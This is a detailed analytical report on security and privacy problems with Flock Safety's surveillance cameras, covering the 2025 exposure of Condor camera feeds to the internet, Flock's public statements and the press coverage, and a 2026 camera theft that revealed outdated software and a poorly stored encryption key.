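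The case codes respond to a real weakness, which is that officers have been able to run searches with a vague reason or none. Wyden cites 11.4 million nationwide searches made over six months, in which more than 14% of the stated reasons were just the word "investigation." Until August 18, 2025, some officers could search other agencies' data without giving any reason. Flock has required every search to include an offense type since December 2025, according to Flock Safety's letter to California agencies. But an officer can just as easily choose a false offense, and ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* reports that an earlier filter accepted "hehehe" as a reason.

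A case code is better than a typed word because a supervisor can look up the case and see whether the car is connected to it. Langley doesn't say that Flock will check the codes against a department's files, so someone in the department has to do it. Officers may skip the code in an emergency, but the system then flags the search for review. The offense filter also depends on honesty, because a detective running a search on behalf of a federal agent could select a permitted crime.

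None of the August measures would have prevented the demonstrations in Dunwoody. Staff must now use two-factor login like everyone else, but the required audits and case codes are for law enforcement customers. Flock's promise to hold demonstrations in less sensitive places relies on training, and employees could still open the other cameras. A stronger safeguard would give sales staff a system filled with made-up data and require the camera owner's approval whenever an employee needs to see real footage.

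## Cameras streaming to the open internet, December 2025

On December 22, 2025, Benn Jordan and 404 Media reported that anyone could watch video from dozens of Flock's Condor cameras over the internet without a password. Unlike the hardware attacks Jordan had demonstrated in November, this took only a web browser, and the viewer could be in another country.

Jordan discovered the exposed cameras and told Jon Gaines, and the two found many of them through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Jordan contacted 404 Media reporter Jason Koebler soon after the November video, according to the outlet's *How Benn Jordan Discovered Flock's Cameras Were Left Streaming to the Internet*. Koebler counted at least 60 exposed Condors in his report, *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves*.

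### What a stranger could do

Each exposed camera offered a live stream and an administrator's control panel. 404 Media found that a visitor could watch the stream, download the past 30 days of video, change settings, read log files and run diagnostics. Law Officer's *Flock Exposed* (2025), which summarizes Jordan's video, reports that 31 days of video were available and adds that the feeds were unencrypted.

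The archive made the exposure much worse because someone who found a camera on a single day could go back through the previous month of footage. Recordings also show people's routines, which a glance at a live feed does not. Jordan, who called the feeds "Netflix for stalkers," told the Florida television station WPTV that a viewer could learn that "this woman walks alone on this forest trail at 7 p.m." (*Flock Safety exposed live police camera feeds in internet data breach*).

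Flock disputes part of this list. In *Update on Limited Condor Device Configuration Issue* (2025), published the day after the 404 Media report, the company said the exposed interface did not allow "camera control." That is compatible with 404 Media's findings, because changing a camera's settings is not necessarily the same as steering it. The disagreement about deleting video is harder to resolve. Roth, in *Dozens of Flock AI camera feeds were just out there*, and WPTV reported that outsiders could delete footage, while Castaldo wrote in March 2026 that nobody could delete or modify recordings through the interface. Neither news report describes anyone deleting a video, and trying it would have risked destroying police evidence.

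### How a camera ends up on the open internet

Every device that communicates over the internet has an address. Companies with many devices often put them on a private network, where only the company's own systems can reach them. On a public network, anyone can try to connect to a device's address. The device may ignore the request, require a password or show its control panel. Shodan constantly contacts addresses across the internet and catalogs the devices that respond, so strangers can find an exposed camera even if nobody has published a link to it.

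Castaldo explains that Flock's cameras normally connect to its cloud through a private cellular network. Sometime in 2025, one of Flock's cellular carriers moved a small number of Condors to the public network that phones use. This put their diagnostic interface, which technicians use to set up and repair cameras, on the internet. The interface had no login because Flock expected only a technician standing at the camera to use it. Flock has since added a username and password, along with a way to detect similar network changes.

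The carrier's change would have done little harm if the interface had already required a password. Flock's explanation focuses on the network, but Flock was responsible for the missing password. Van Pelt makes this point in reply to Castaldo, arguing that only the carrier's configuration kept strangers out. Castaldo says Flock's engineers ask "what if" questions when they design a product. A failure of the private network is an obvious case to ask about. Van Pelt, who identifies the carrier as Verizon, also claims that Verizon's employees could have watched the cameras even when the network was working properly. This may be true of a few network engineers, but van Pelt offers no evidence that Verizon's staff in general could have done so.

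Flock had given police a somewhat different explanation. In an email that WPTV obtained through a public records request, Chris Colwell, a Flock senior vice president, wrote that the cameras were part of a standard test of how well they worked with cellular carriers. Both accounts could be true if the carrier moved the cameras during the test. But a test suggests that Flock had some part in the change, whereas Castaldo attributes it to the carrier alone. Colwell's account would also mean that Flock ran the test on cameras filming real streets and parks.

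### How 404 Media checked the feeds

Koebler drove to Bakersfield, California, stood under a Condor camera mounted above a traffic signal, and watched its feed on his phone. When he waved, he could see himself on the feed, and so could colleagues hundreds of miles away. He repeated the test at a second camera in the city. The tests showed that the streams were live, which screenshots alone could not have done.

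404 Media also obtained cities' contracts for Condors and matched a handful of other feeds to cities and towns. Jordan filmed himself in front of several cameras on the Peachtree Creek Greenway, a path in Brookhaven, Georgia. According to the combined accounts of Engadget and Castaldo, he read out Flock's response to his earlier findings in front of one Condor, then downloaded the camera's recording of it for his video. The test confirmed that outsiders could download stored video as well as watch live.

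The visits covered only a small share of the cameras, so the total depends mainly on what Jordan and Gaines found through Shodan. 404 Media's figure of at least 60 covers only Condors. Engadget reports at least 70 Flock cameras and says "many" were Condors, while Law Officer gives "nearly 70" devices of all kinds. The figures of 60 and 70 probably describe the same discovery, with 404 Media counting one model and Engadget rounding up the total for all devices. It is unclear what the other devices were, but they may have been Condors that 404 Media had not confirmed, since Flock Safety says the problem affected no plate readers, audio devices or trailers.

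Flock has described the number of exposed cameras only as "very small" and declined to give a figure at the time, according to PetaPixel's *Big Brother Left the Door Open* (2025). Seventy cameras would be less than 0.1% of the 120,000 Flock is said to have. A higher proportion of Condors was exposed, but Flock doesn't publish how many it has installed. The total could exceed 70, since Jordan and Gaines could count only the cameras they found.

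### What the cameras showed

The reporters and Jordan watched children on playground swings, a woman walking her dog near Atlanta, shoppers in a Macy's parking lot and drivers waiting at a stoplight. Jordan told 404 Media that the playground affected him most because "you could see unattended kids." He also saw a man leaving his house in New York and a couple arguing at a street market in Atlanta, Roth reports. The cameras often zoomed in on people automatically. On the Greenway, one followed a man on rollerblades, who appeared on another exposed camera minutes later. When he stopped, the picture was sharp enough to show him watching rollerblading videos on his phone.

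*Metro security camera breach included Cedar Rapids* (Hunter, 2025) reports that Jordan watched from his home in Atlanta as police and an ambulance crew in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, responded to a mental health call. This is hard to reconcile with Flock Safety's statement that no "sensitive or confidential information was accessed or accessible." The company reasons that the cameras film public places, and Castaldo argues that a viewer would see no more than someone standing under the camera. That is roughly true of one camera at one moment, but a person on the sidewalk can't watch dozens of places at once or rewind a month, and people nearby would notice someone who stood at a playground every day.

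Jordan also showed that a viewer could identify some of these people. Law Officer reports that he started from one face in the footage and found professional, medical and financial details within minutes. A viewer could also use another company's data to link a visible license plate to a home address. Some cities publish police logs with names and addresses, which a viewer could match to an incident on camera. The accounts of Jordan's demonstration don't include the number of attempts or failures, so it's unclear how often identification would work.

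Jason Hunyar, who walks on the Greenway with his wife, recognized it in Jordan's video. He told the Atlanta Community Press Collective that it was "an unsettling feeling" (*‘Communities are watching’*, 2026). He learned from the video that Flock had cameras in his community, and he later requested Dunwoody's access logs.

### What Flock told its customers

Flock said on December 23 that it had "promptly corrected" the problem, installed security updates on the affected cameras and notified the affected customers directly. It didn't say when it first learned of the problem, so we can't judge how prompt the correction was.

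Van Pelt claims in *The Column Disappeared. So Did the Explanation* that Flock did not proactively notify its customers. Events in Cedar Rapids suggest that this is partly right. According to Hunter, police there learned about the problem on Monday, December 22, the day Jordan's video and the 404 Media report came out. Flock did contact at least one affected department, but apparently not until the story was public or about to be.

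Cedar Rapids gave one of the fullest public accounts of any affected city, but it was incomplete. Nieland (2025) reported on December 24, in *Vendor error ‘exposed’ some Cedar Rapids police cameras*, that the city's police department said the problem affected at least one downtown camera. Two days later, Hunter wrote that the issue involved the department's five Condors. The department relayed Flock's assurance that "safeguards are in place to prevent further unauthorized access" and said the camera system continued to help public safety. The city's 70 plate readers were not affected.

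WPTV asked police agencies in its part of Florida whether they had Condor cameras and whether strangers had been able to watch the feeds. Only Vero Beach acknowledged having Condors, and it said the exposure hadn't affected them. The other agencies declined to answer either question.

In Douglas County, Colorado, the exposed camera was at Sandstone Ranch, a public open space near Larkspur. Sheriff Darren Weekly had defended Flock in 2025, but he said in July 2026 that the exposure had shaken his confidence in the company, according to Axios' *Douglas County sheriff drops Flock for Axon* (2026). He had told Langley, "We have problems." The camera was not the only reason he lost trust, as he also mentioned other issues without giving details. Still, his reaction suggests that some police took the exposure more seriously than Flock did in its public statements.

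### How long the feeds were open

Flock originally said the interface was "temporarily" accessible, and Castaldo later wrote that this lasted "a short amount of time." Neither gave dates. Castaldo also complained that Jordan didn't report the problem to Flock but "chose to conceal it," traveled to a camera, filmed himself and edited a video. If that is right, at least one feed stayed open from the day Jordan found it until he had made the trip and downloaded the recording. The Bakersfield feeds also had to stay open long enough for Koebler to get there. Since Jordan approached 404 Media soon after his November video, the exposure may well have lasted for weeks.

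Cedar Rapids' five downtown cameras were due to go live around the beginning of August 2025, according to The Gazette (2025). If these are the five Condors that Hunter describes, strangers could have watched their footage for less than five months. This is a rough upper limit, and there is no comparable one for the other cities because Flock has not said when in 2025 the carrier moved the cameras.

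Castaldo's complaint raises a fair question about Jordan's choice. A private warning might have led Flock to close the feeds sooner, and while they stayed open, anyone else who found them could watch the same playgrounds. Van Pelt defends Jordan, arguing that Flock had mishandled Gaines's earlier reports and might have tried to bury this one. That is a good reason to publish but a weaker reason not to tell Flock first, since Jordan could have recorded his evidence, warned the company and published the video once the feeds were closed.

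### Who else watched

No public evidence shows that a stalker, burglar or foreign government used the feeds. But anyone could find the cameras through a public search engine, and Jordan and Gaines are probably not the only people who search it for cameras. The interface required no login that would have identified visitors.

Flock may know more about the exposure than it has said. The cameras kept log files, and the carrier may have records of the traffic to them. These might show how many outside addresses connected, when they connected and how much video they downloaded, although an address often doesn't reveal who was using it. Flock says it has closed the interface, so it could publish those totals, the dates of the exposure and a list of the affected places without helping an attacker. People who used the Greenway or the playground that autumn currently have no way to find out whether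 a stranger has a recording of them.

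## Flock's defense and the press coverage, January to June 2026

Two weeks after 404 Media reported on the open Condors, Flock published a blog post titled "Has Flock Been Hacked?" that said it had not. Chris Castaldo, who became security chief at the end of 2025, gave a longer defense in March. Flock's strongest argument is that nearly all of its data is in the cloud, and nobody had shown a way into the cloud from a camera. The hardware attacks required someone to visit a camera, and the researchers had tested devices that lacked Flock's updates. Flock also encrypts its data, employs more than 20 security engineers and hires outside auditors whose reports any customer can read. Castaldo writes that no company is "unhackable," and that customers should "run for the hills" if a security chief claims otherwise.

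The most detailed replies came from H.C. van Pelt, who campaigns against the company. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* identifies van Pelt as the creator of Have I Been Flocked and reports that Flock targeted the site's web hosts, accusing the site of violating Flock's intellectual property rights. Van Pelt's articles are sarcastic and sometimes wrong. In January, for example, van Pelt wrote that Flock had registered only four flaws in the CVE catalog, which by then had 15 entries for its products. The figure of four probably comes from Flock's May 2025 notice, which listed four kinds of flaw. But van Pelt also quotes contracts and emails at length, and these are often more useful than the commentary.

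### "Never been hacked"

Flock narrowed its claim that it had never been hacked. On December 8, 2025, chief executive Garrett Langley told police in Staunton, Virginia, by email that "Flock has never been hacked. Ever." Van Pelt's article *Flock CEO Claims Watching the Watchers is Unfair and One-Sided* includes the full email. In January 2026 the company made the claim about its "cloud infrastructure," and in June about its "cloud platform."

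Langley's version was wrong by Flock's own account. Eight weeks earlier, Flock Safety's *Notice of Salesforce Drift Incident* (2025) had disclosed that attackers got into the company's account with Salesforce, a service businesses use to keep track of customers. The attackers got in through a connected sales tool, in a campaign against more than 750 companies, and may have taken names, work email addresses, phone numbers, the text of support requests and notes on camera locations. Flock said they had not reached the systems that run its products. The breach was minor compared with a theft of plate records, but Flock warned customers that criminals might use the details for phishing.

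Flock's narrower claim, about its cloud, was easier to defend because neither Gaines nor Jordan had entered it. Flock was also right that the police searches on van Pelt's site did not come from a hack. 404 Media found that police departments had released the logs themselves without removing the plate numbers. But the claim about the cloud doesn't cover cameras left open to the internet or passwords stolen from customers, and it may not cover Flock's other systems. According to 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI*, the company accidentally exposed training materials and an internal panel that tracked the work of people labeling footage for its software.

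Flock added in the January post that no attacker had ever "accessed or exfiltrated" customer data. Van Pelt points out that a version of Flock's contract defines customer data as the images, audio and video a customer receives through Flock's website, and excludes the "raw Footage" that the hardware captures. Under that definition, a stranger could download a month of video from a Condor without accessing customer data. But Cedar Rapids, whose Condors were among those exposed, told researchers that its contract counted footage as customer data. For that city, Flock's claim is true only if Jordan, who watched its cameras from Atlanta, doesn't count as an attacker. Nothing shows that Flock chose its words with the contract in mind, but it could have avoided the question by saying that outsiders had watched some customers' video.

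Even the narrow claim may no longer be true. *Flock now says it got hacked mere weeks before Bishop Fox arrived* (van Pelt, 2026) quotes a letter of September 25, 2026, in which Flock's lawyers wrote that someone had used an exposed access key to "unlawfully access Flock's system."

### "All of low severity"

Castaldo writes that Gaines's findings were "all of low severity" and that the risk to customers or their data was "near zero." He doesn't say which severity scale he used. On the commonly used scale, only five of the 15 catalog entries are low, and CISA rated two of the others 9.8. The "low severity" description seems to date from the May 2025 notice, in which Flock Safety applied it to the first few kinds of flaw.

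Castaldo may have been referring to the risk to the records in Flock's cloud rather than the severity of each flaw. That claim would be more defensible, but it would leave out the risk to people who drive past a camera that an intruder controls. Van Pelt argues that many of the findings count as high severity under the US Justice Department's framework, which governs much of the data, but doesn't go through them one by one.

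Castaldo also attacked a claim that Jordan doesn't seem to have made. He wrote that the November video claimed to have "hacked 80,000 Flock cameras," and said this showed how little credibility its makers had. According to van Pelt, the closest thing Jordan said was that over 80,000 of the cameras exist and that "we got some and we hacked them." The video's title, "We Hacked Flock Safety Cameras in under 30 Seconds," could still make viewers think the cameras were in use at the roadside.

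Flock Safety's *Security Claims & Facts*, a handout that reached at least one local government, also contains the disputed quotation, which exaggerates what Jordan claimed. The handout understates what he showed, saying that the YouTuber had gained limited access to "one older generation camera" when he had tested several devices.

### Encryption and audits

Flock said in the handout that it encrypts all customer data "at rest, in transit, and while stored in the cloud." No researcher has refuted the cloud claim. The claim is much weaker for the devices, because Gaines and Jordan read files on their cameras without breaking any encryption, and the open Condor feeds were reportedly unencrypted too. Castaldo's March post didn't mention encryption, although it was one of the points critics had pressed hardest.

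Van Pelt proposes that Flock settle the matter by publishing the certificate numbers for its encryption software. The FBI's rules require encryption software that has passed a federal test, known as FIPS 140, and each product that passes gets a numbered certificate. Van Pelt knows of no case in which Flock has published its numbers, though that doesn't prove that Flock lacks certificates.

The outside audits are real, but most of them examine how the company organizes its security, and van Pelt is right that they don't show whether a particular camera has a flaw. Castaldo lists a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. He calls it "the bare minimum." He also lists five certificates from the ISO family of international standards, including ISO 27001 for information security. Flock was already citing ISO 27001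 in May 2025, but it still installed cameras that year whose control panels had no password.

Some of the other items are weaker still. Langley's email listed HECVAT and FERPA among Flock's security standards, but van Pelt explains that the first is a questionnaire schools send to suppliers and the second is a student privacy law. Castaldo dropped both but kept compliance with the NDAA, which restricts purchases from certain foreign suppliers. He also named CJIS ACE. According to van Pelt, this is an assessment sold by a private company in Florida, although it sounds like an FBI approval.

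Castaldo writes that the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office's cybercrime bureau assessed Flock's plate reader and "found no issues." This is the most relevant evidence about the cameras themselves, but he doesn't say what the bureau tried or which model it tested. If the bureau checked an updated camera for the flaws in Gaines's white paper, its report would be good evidence that Flock had fixed them, and publishing it would help Flock more than another certificate. Flock had also hired the security firm Bishop Fox in February to attack its products.

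### "Activist groups"

In his December 8, 2025, email to the Staunton police, Langley called Flock's critics "activist groups" who want to defund the police and "normalize lawlessness." Engadget quotes these words but attributes them only to Flock and gives no date. Langley also wrote that Flock and its police customers were "under coordinated attack" and that the activists were now "producing YouTube videos with misleading headlines." He reportedly sent the email to all of Flock's law enforcement customers (Stanley, 2026, *Flock CEO Goes Ballistic on Critics*).

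Langley named no researcher, so Engadget's statement that Flock was smearing "security researchers including Jordan" is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because Jordan had released his video on hacking Flock cameras the month before. Langley sent the email two weeks before the public learned of the open Condors, so it was not a response to that discovery, though a reader of Engadget might assume it was. Flock returned to the theme later, when WPTV asked about the exposed feeds and a spokesperson complained that outside coverage had made the problem seem "more extensive" than it was.

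Staunton's police chief, Jim Williams, replied to Langley that he didn't believe the police were under attack. He said local citizens were raising concerns about surveillance, and called this "democracy in action." Langley answered more mildly that he understood, and complained of waking up every day to misleading stories. The city released the exchange, Cville Country reported, and ended its relationship with Flock. In its announcement, the city said that Langley's narrative "does not reflect the city's values," according to Cville Right Now.

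Flock made similar remarks on other occasions. In 2025 Langley told Forbes that the mapping project DeFlock was a "terroristic organization," as quoted in a 404 Media article on a campaign against Flock's critics. In early January 2026, after 404 Media reported on the unredacted police logs, Flock blamed "activists trying to let murderers go free," Stanley writes. Stanley works for the ACLU, which opposes mass surveillance of drivers, but he is quoting Flock directly.

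Flock's security staff used a different tone when they addressed researchers directly. In *Holding Ourselves to the Highest Standard to Protect Community Data*, Castaldo (2026) invited outsiders to report flaws through the company's disclosure program and promised to review every submission. He said Flock would give deeper access only to testers with professional credentials, liability insurance and background checks, and that this was "not a judgment on anyone's intentions." These are sensible conditions for a test on live police data. But seven weeks later he accused one researcher of acquiring a camera illegally and another of concealing a flaw, which would have given other researchers reason to hesitate before contacting Flock.

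### What Engadget reported

Engadget's article of June 28, 2026, summarized the security flaws, police misuse, misread license plates and the difficulty cities had in leaving their contracts, for readers who might not have followed these stories. It contained no new security finding. The security section relied mainly on Jordan's two videos, and other parts drew on 404 Media, two state branches of the ACLU and the Denver station 9News.

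404 Media's original report confirms that Jordan discovered the open Condor cameras and that viewing them required no password. Engadget also states that taking over a camera through its own Wi-Fi network required physical access, a condition Flock had stressed since May 2025.

However, the Engadget article gives Jordan too much credit. It attributes "many of the most critical exploits" to him and describes him as a musician with no formal background in security research. Gaines, a professional tester, had found the hardware flaws and reported them to Flock months before Jordan's first video. The article names Gaines once, as "John," and mentions neither the white paper nor the catalog entries. This makes the evidence look more like an amateur's work than it was, and easier for Flock to dismiss as a YouTube stunt.

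Engadget also refers to "physical access to the outdoor cameras" without explaining that the researchers had bought their devices second-hand. *AI Surveillance* (2025), from the campaign site Ban the Cams, includes that detail. The exposed USB ports that Engadget mentions were on the Compute Box, not on a camera. The article leaves out the plate readers that connected to Jordan's Wi-Fi network without anyone touching them, so it understates what an attacker could do from nearby.

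Engadget's comparison of Flock with other technology companies is only half right. It says that most of them invite reports through bug bounty programs, which pay researchers for finding flaws, or at least credit the researchers, while Flock smears them. Flock did have a bounty program, although it didn't cover Gaines's hardware research. The complaint about credit is stronger, since Flock didn't mention Gaines in its first notice.

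Engadget's broadest claim, made in June 2026, was that Flock "cannot seem to go very long without vulnerabilities becoming exposed." Its examples were two episodes from the last two months of 2025, and it didn't mention that Flock had since added a login to the Condor's diagnostic interface. It also left out the stolen customer passwords, which would have supported its case better than some of the hardware flaws. The findings of September 2026 fit the claim more closely than any evidence Engadget had at the time.

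### How the story spread

Some details changed as other outlets repeated them. A day after Engadget's article, The Next Web's *Flock's surveillance cameras are spreading fast across the US* (2026) retold most of it and called Gaines only "a fellow researcher." Engadget had counted more than 100,000 plate readers of all makes, most of them Flock's. The Next Web attributed all of them to Flock in its subheading, though it gave the figure correctly further down. The mistake turned out to be small, because DeFlock's map showed more than 100,000 Flock readers by August.

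SFist (2026) had made a more serious error in January, when it wrote that Condors "can even do facial recognition." 404 Media had reported only that the cameras zoom in on faces, which doesn't require software that identifies people. Flock Safety's *Safety Is a Fundamental Right* denies that the company uses facial recognition. But it also claims that Flock cannot "track individuals," which is hard to believe because one of its cameras followed a man on rollerblades along a path in Georgia.

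Nearly all the coverage of the two episodes is based on the work of Jordan, Gaines and the reporters who checked their work in person, so the number of articles can make the evidence look broader than it is. For example, the security expert Bruce Schneier reposted part of 404 Media's report in *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras* (Schneier, 2026), which brought it to a knowledgeable audience but didn't add a separate test.

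Flock doesn't appear to have replied to Engadget or The Next Web. It had published an account of its security on June 10, and a version dated July 24 is still online. In that version, Flock doesn't mention the Condor cameras that strangers had watched.

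## The camera taken from a pole, September 2026

On September 16, 2026, 404 Media and WIRED described a Flock camera that had been photographing traffic until a group of hackers pulled it down from above a road and copied nearly everything in its storage. Flock had dismissed the 2025 hardware research partly because the tested device "was never deployed to a customer," an objection that doesn't apply to this camera. *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software, Revealing How the Company Tracks Cars* (Cox, 2026) gives 404 Media's account of the joint investigation. It appeared on the day two members of Congress announced the No FLOCK Act, a bill to restrict plate readers, according to *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026).

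The hackers call themselves stegan0gram. One of them told the reporters that the group would rather study the cameras than smash them, and "find the secrets of those spying on us." The same hacker mentioned "cameras" and their solar equipment, so the group may have taken more than one, but the published files come from a single camera.

Stegan0gram also said it was publishing its method hoping others would copy it. That could lead to more thefts, since people were already attacking the cameras. Cox writes that police in several places had arrested people on suspicion of sabotaging them, and that one department had 3D-printed a decoy to catch vandals. Flock's 2025 argument that a pole keeps attackers away looks weaker when people are pulling cameras off poles.

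The group gave its files to 404 Media and to Distributed Denial of Secrets (DDoSecrets), a nonprofit that publishes leaked and hacked data. DDoSecrets passed them to WIRED, which analyzed them with 404 Media. On the morning the articles appeared, DDoSecrets published copies of the camera's partitions, the separate sections of its storage. Micah Lee, a security researcher and journalist, downloaded them and wrote a first analysis the same day, *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials* (Lee, 2026). Lee believes the camera "very likely" came from Wauwatosa, a suburb of Milwaukee, and shows a Google Street View picture of it.

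Publishing the files lets other specialists check the findings, which they could not do with most earlier claims about Flock's cameras. But it also lets criminals study the software for ways into cameras still in use.

### What the hackers recovered

The table separates the data the hackers recovered from items that appear only as counts in the camera's logs. The figures come from TechSpot and Slashdot's *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software, Revealing How the Company Tracks Cars* (2026), which quotes the 404 Media article at length.

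| Figure | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 27,321 | Video clips of one to two seconds | Recovered files |
| 11 | Clips in which tests found a person | Tests on the recovered clips |
| About 1.6 million | Images the camera generated | Logs covering about 21 days |
| About 50,200 | Vehicles it photographed | The same logs |
| About 3,300 | Vehicles on a typical day | The same logs |
| 4,454 | Vehicles on the busiest day | The same logs |
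| More than 27,000 | Failed attempts to save a full-resolution image | Logs |

The camera generated 1.6 million images, according to its logs, but some of the coverage confused that figure with the number the hackers recovered. TechSpot wrote in its headline that they "found" 1.6 million images, and they extracted that many according to the summary of *Former Secret Service cybercrime expert weighs in on privacy after hackers breach* (Sinkewicz, 2026), a Fox Business article. The hackers did recover still pictures as well as video, Constantin writes, but the log count doesn't show how many.

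The logs cover several separate periods, not three consecutive weeks. Some of the days are probably incomplete, because 21 full days at 3,300 vehicles a day would give about 69,000 vehicles, and only 50,200 were recorded. The total probably counts passes rather than different cars, so someone who drove to work along this road would be counted every day.

The clips have no sound and a lower resolution than the still pictures. Together they last between 8 and 15 hours. 404 Media blacked out a license plate in one of the images it published from the camera, which suggests that at least some plates are legible. A thief could read those by eye, without access to Flock's servers, and learn who had driven past.

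### How long the footage stayed on the camera

Flock had played down the risk of theft by saying that little footage stays on a camera. In its May 2025 security alert, the company wrote that images on its devices "are regularly deleted." TechSpot concludes that the new findings seem to contradict these assurances.

The number of clips supports TechSpot's account. If each clip shows one vehicle, 27,321 clips would cover six days of traffic even at the busiest daily rate in the logs, and about eight days at the typical rate. The period would be shorter if the camera saved several clips of each vehicle. The dates on the clips would be better evidence, and anyone with the recordings could check them.

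Flock's assurance may still hold for the pictures the camera uploads. The same 2025 alert describes the plate readers as recording "still images of vehicles," so the company may have meant only those when it promised deletion. A town that read the alert would have had no reason to think its plate readers were storing video.

The camera also failed more than 27,000 times to save a full-resolution image because its storage was full, and its logs contain tens of thousands of related errors, crashes and reboots. This suggests that the camera wasn't promptly deleting what it no longer needed, though a weak cellular signal could also have caused a backlog. We can't tell from one camera how common the problem is. It matters to police too, because a car that passes while the camera is restarting might not be recorded.

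### What the camera looks for

The camera has a processor like those in midrange phones and runs about 20 apps that Flock wrote, according to Constantin. Its software looks for vehicles, license plates, bicycles and people. When it detects a person, it records the person's position in the picture and a confidence score, according to 404 Media, as quoted by Slashdot. Flock's statement that its plate readers record vehicles and not people is therefore hard to defend, at least for this model.

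The tests found people in only 11 of this camera's 27,321 clips, about one in 2,500, and all of them were riding motorcycles. The camera was pointing at a road, and drivers behind a windshield are harder to detect. The same software might detect far more people on a camera facing a crosswalk.

404 Media wrote in its headline that the files reveal how Flock "tracks" people, which goes further than the published findings. Tracking requires the system to recognize the same person in a later picture, and the findings show only that the camera detects people in individual pictures. Police do use Flock's FreeForm search to look for people by their clothing, and a camera that marks people in its pictures could make such searches easier. Marking people could equally help Flock leave them out of its records, and the detection feature alone doesn't show which purpose it serves.

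TechSpot reports that the investigators found no sign of active facial recognition. This supports Flock's denial that it uses the technology, but only for the camera itself, because the camera's contents can't show everything Flock's servers do with a picture.

The software also sometimes mistook bumper stickers and other graphics for license plates, including an American flag patch on a motorcyclist's saddlebag. A close-up of a political or religious sticker could reveal a driver's beliefs. The harm would depend on whether the camera uploads these close-ups and how long Flock keeps them.

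### A key stored beside the data

Encryption protects the data on a stolen device only if the thief doesn't also get the key. According to Constantin, the hackers got into the camera's Android system and found several sections of storage that Flock had not encrypted. One of them held the encryption key for another section, which contained much of the camera's video and still pictures.

Anyone who copied the whole storage therefore had both the encrypted recordings and the means to decrypt them. The hackers didn't have to guess the key or find a weakness in the encryption method, so a stronger method would not have stopped them. Flock's encryption of these recordings gave almost no protection against theft of the camera, which is the main danger for a roadside device.

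Flock did face a practical difficulty. A phone can stay locked until its owner types a passcode, but a camera on a pole has to restart by itself after its battery runs down, so it needs a way to unlock its own storage. The usual solution is to keep the key in a protected part of the processor that can use the key but won't release it. A copy of the storage is then useless without that processor. A thief who has the whole camera also has the processor and can try to trick it, but that is much harder than reading a key from a file.

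Flock may have done something like this elsewhere on the camera. Cox writes that much of the most sensitive storage "remained encrypted and inaccessible." If the hackers tried to open it and failed, Flock evidently knew how to protect data on the device and made a specific mistake with the key to the recordings. That mistake would be easier to fix than a lack of working encryption.

This camera was also somewhat better protected than the ones Gaines and Jordan examined, whose files they could read without a key. Flock may have added encryption in the meantime, or the cameras may be different models.

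### Eight years behind

Lee first looked at the age of the software. Flock built this version of the camera's operating system on June 5, 2025, using Android 8.1, which Google released in 2017. Every Android system has a security patch level, a date that indicates how up to date it is with Google's security fixes. This camera's date was June 5, 2018, seven years before Flock built the system. Google kept publishing fixes for Android 8.1 until 2021, so Flock appears to have left out more than three years of available fixes.

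The camera's Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware, also dates from 2017. Linux developers released fixes for that kernel series until May 2019, and the camera's copy is 69 releases behind the last one. Flock could have installed those releases without moving to a newer series, although it would have had to check that each one worked with its hardware.

Anyone can confirm these dates and version numbers in the published files. Lee's conclusion that the camera is missing eight years of security updates is less certain. A company can add individual fixes to old software without changing its version number or patch date, and Castaldo says that Flock's engineers do this. The old number and date therefore don't prove that a particular flaw is still there, but they do make it Flock's responsibility to show that it has been fixed. Flock could publish a list of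 the fixes it has added, and outside specialists could check the published kernel for those fixes.

Lee names two known flaws that the camera probably has. One is in the driver for its Qualcomm graphics chip, and Qualcomm fixed it in May 2021. The other is in the kernel's networking code and was fixed in December 2018. Either could let a program already running on the camera take full control of it, but an attacker would first need another way to run a program there. Lee acknowledges having no camera on which to test the flaws.

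The stolen camera was probably a first-generation Falcon, since Castaldo names that model as the one still running Android 8.1. Van Pelt says Qualcomm issued its last security update for the Falcon's chip in late 2020. If that is right, Qualcomm's repair for the graphics flaw came too late for this chip, and Flock would have had to adapt the repair, which would make this flaw the harder one for Flock to fix.

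The later the hackers took the camera, the worse the June 2025 date reflects on Flock. If they took it in the summer of 2026, it had gone about a year without a new operating system, even though Flock presents central updates as one of its main strengths. Flock can probably update its apps separately, so those may have been newer. In his post of September 22, 2026, Castaldo writes that Flock has "already deployed" a hardened version of the firmware to this generation of cameras, but he doesn't say when. If that is the June 2025 version, Lee's findings apply to the hardened version.

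### Flock's reply

Flock's statement to 404 Media and WIRED did not address the key or the age of the software. The company said nobody had reported the flaws through its vulnerability disclosure policy and that it did "not have enough detail to assess the claims being made." It invited the hackers to submit their findings. According to TechSpot, it also warned that removing or tampering with its cameras is illegal.

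The reply was reasonable if the reporters had described the findings only in outline, since companies often can't judge a flaw from a summary. But after DDoSecrets released the files that same morning, the lack of detail was no longer a good reason. Flock also wrote the software and owns thousands of similar cameras, so it could check where they store their keys.

It was also unrealistic to expect stegan0gram to report its findings to Flock, because explaining how it found the key would have meant admitting that it had stolen the camera. A disclosure policy is useful for researchers who want to work within the law, but other people will find flaws too. Flock can still fairly complain that the group told the public how to repeat the break-in without giving the company any time to protect its cameras.

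Castaldo came closer to an answer six days later, when he announced that Flock had added Secure Boot to its older plate readers, though he didn't mention stegan0gram. With Secure Boot, each stage of the startup software checks the digital signature of the next. Flock had left this kind of check switched off on the Compute Box. Castaldo presented the change as the fix for a "publicly reported vulnerability" that let people who had "illicitly acquired" older cameras access the pictures stored on them.

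In saying so, he acknowledged that thieves had obtained pictures from the cameras. He called these a "limited number of images," an odd description if he meant to include this camera, with its 27,321 video clips.

Secure Boot may not solve the problem that stegan0gram exposed. It would stop a thief from getting into a camera by starting it with altered software, but it doesn't encrypt anything. Someone who copied the storage another way would still find the key if Flock had left it in the same place. Castaldo doesn't mention the key. To fix this, Flock would also need to move the key into protected hardware or keep recordings on the camera for less time.

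The timing suggests that Flock did not develop the fix in response to the theft. Castaldo says it addresses a finding from a security test that ended in March 2026. The stolen camera's operating system is older than that test, so the camera probably didn't have the new protection. A fair test of the fix would be for independent testers to try to read the recordings on an updated camera.

### Whether the hackers reached the cloud

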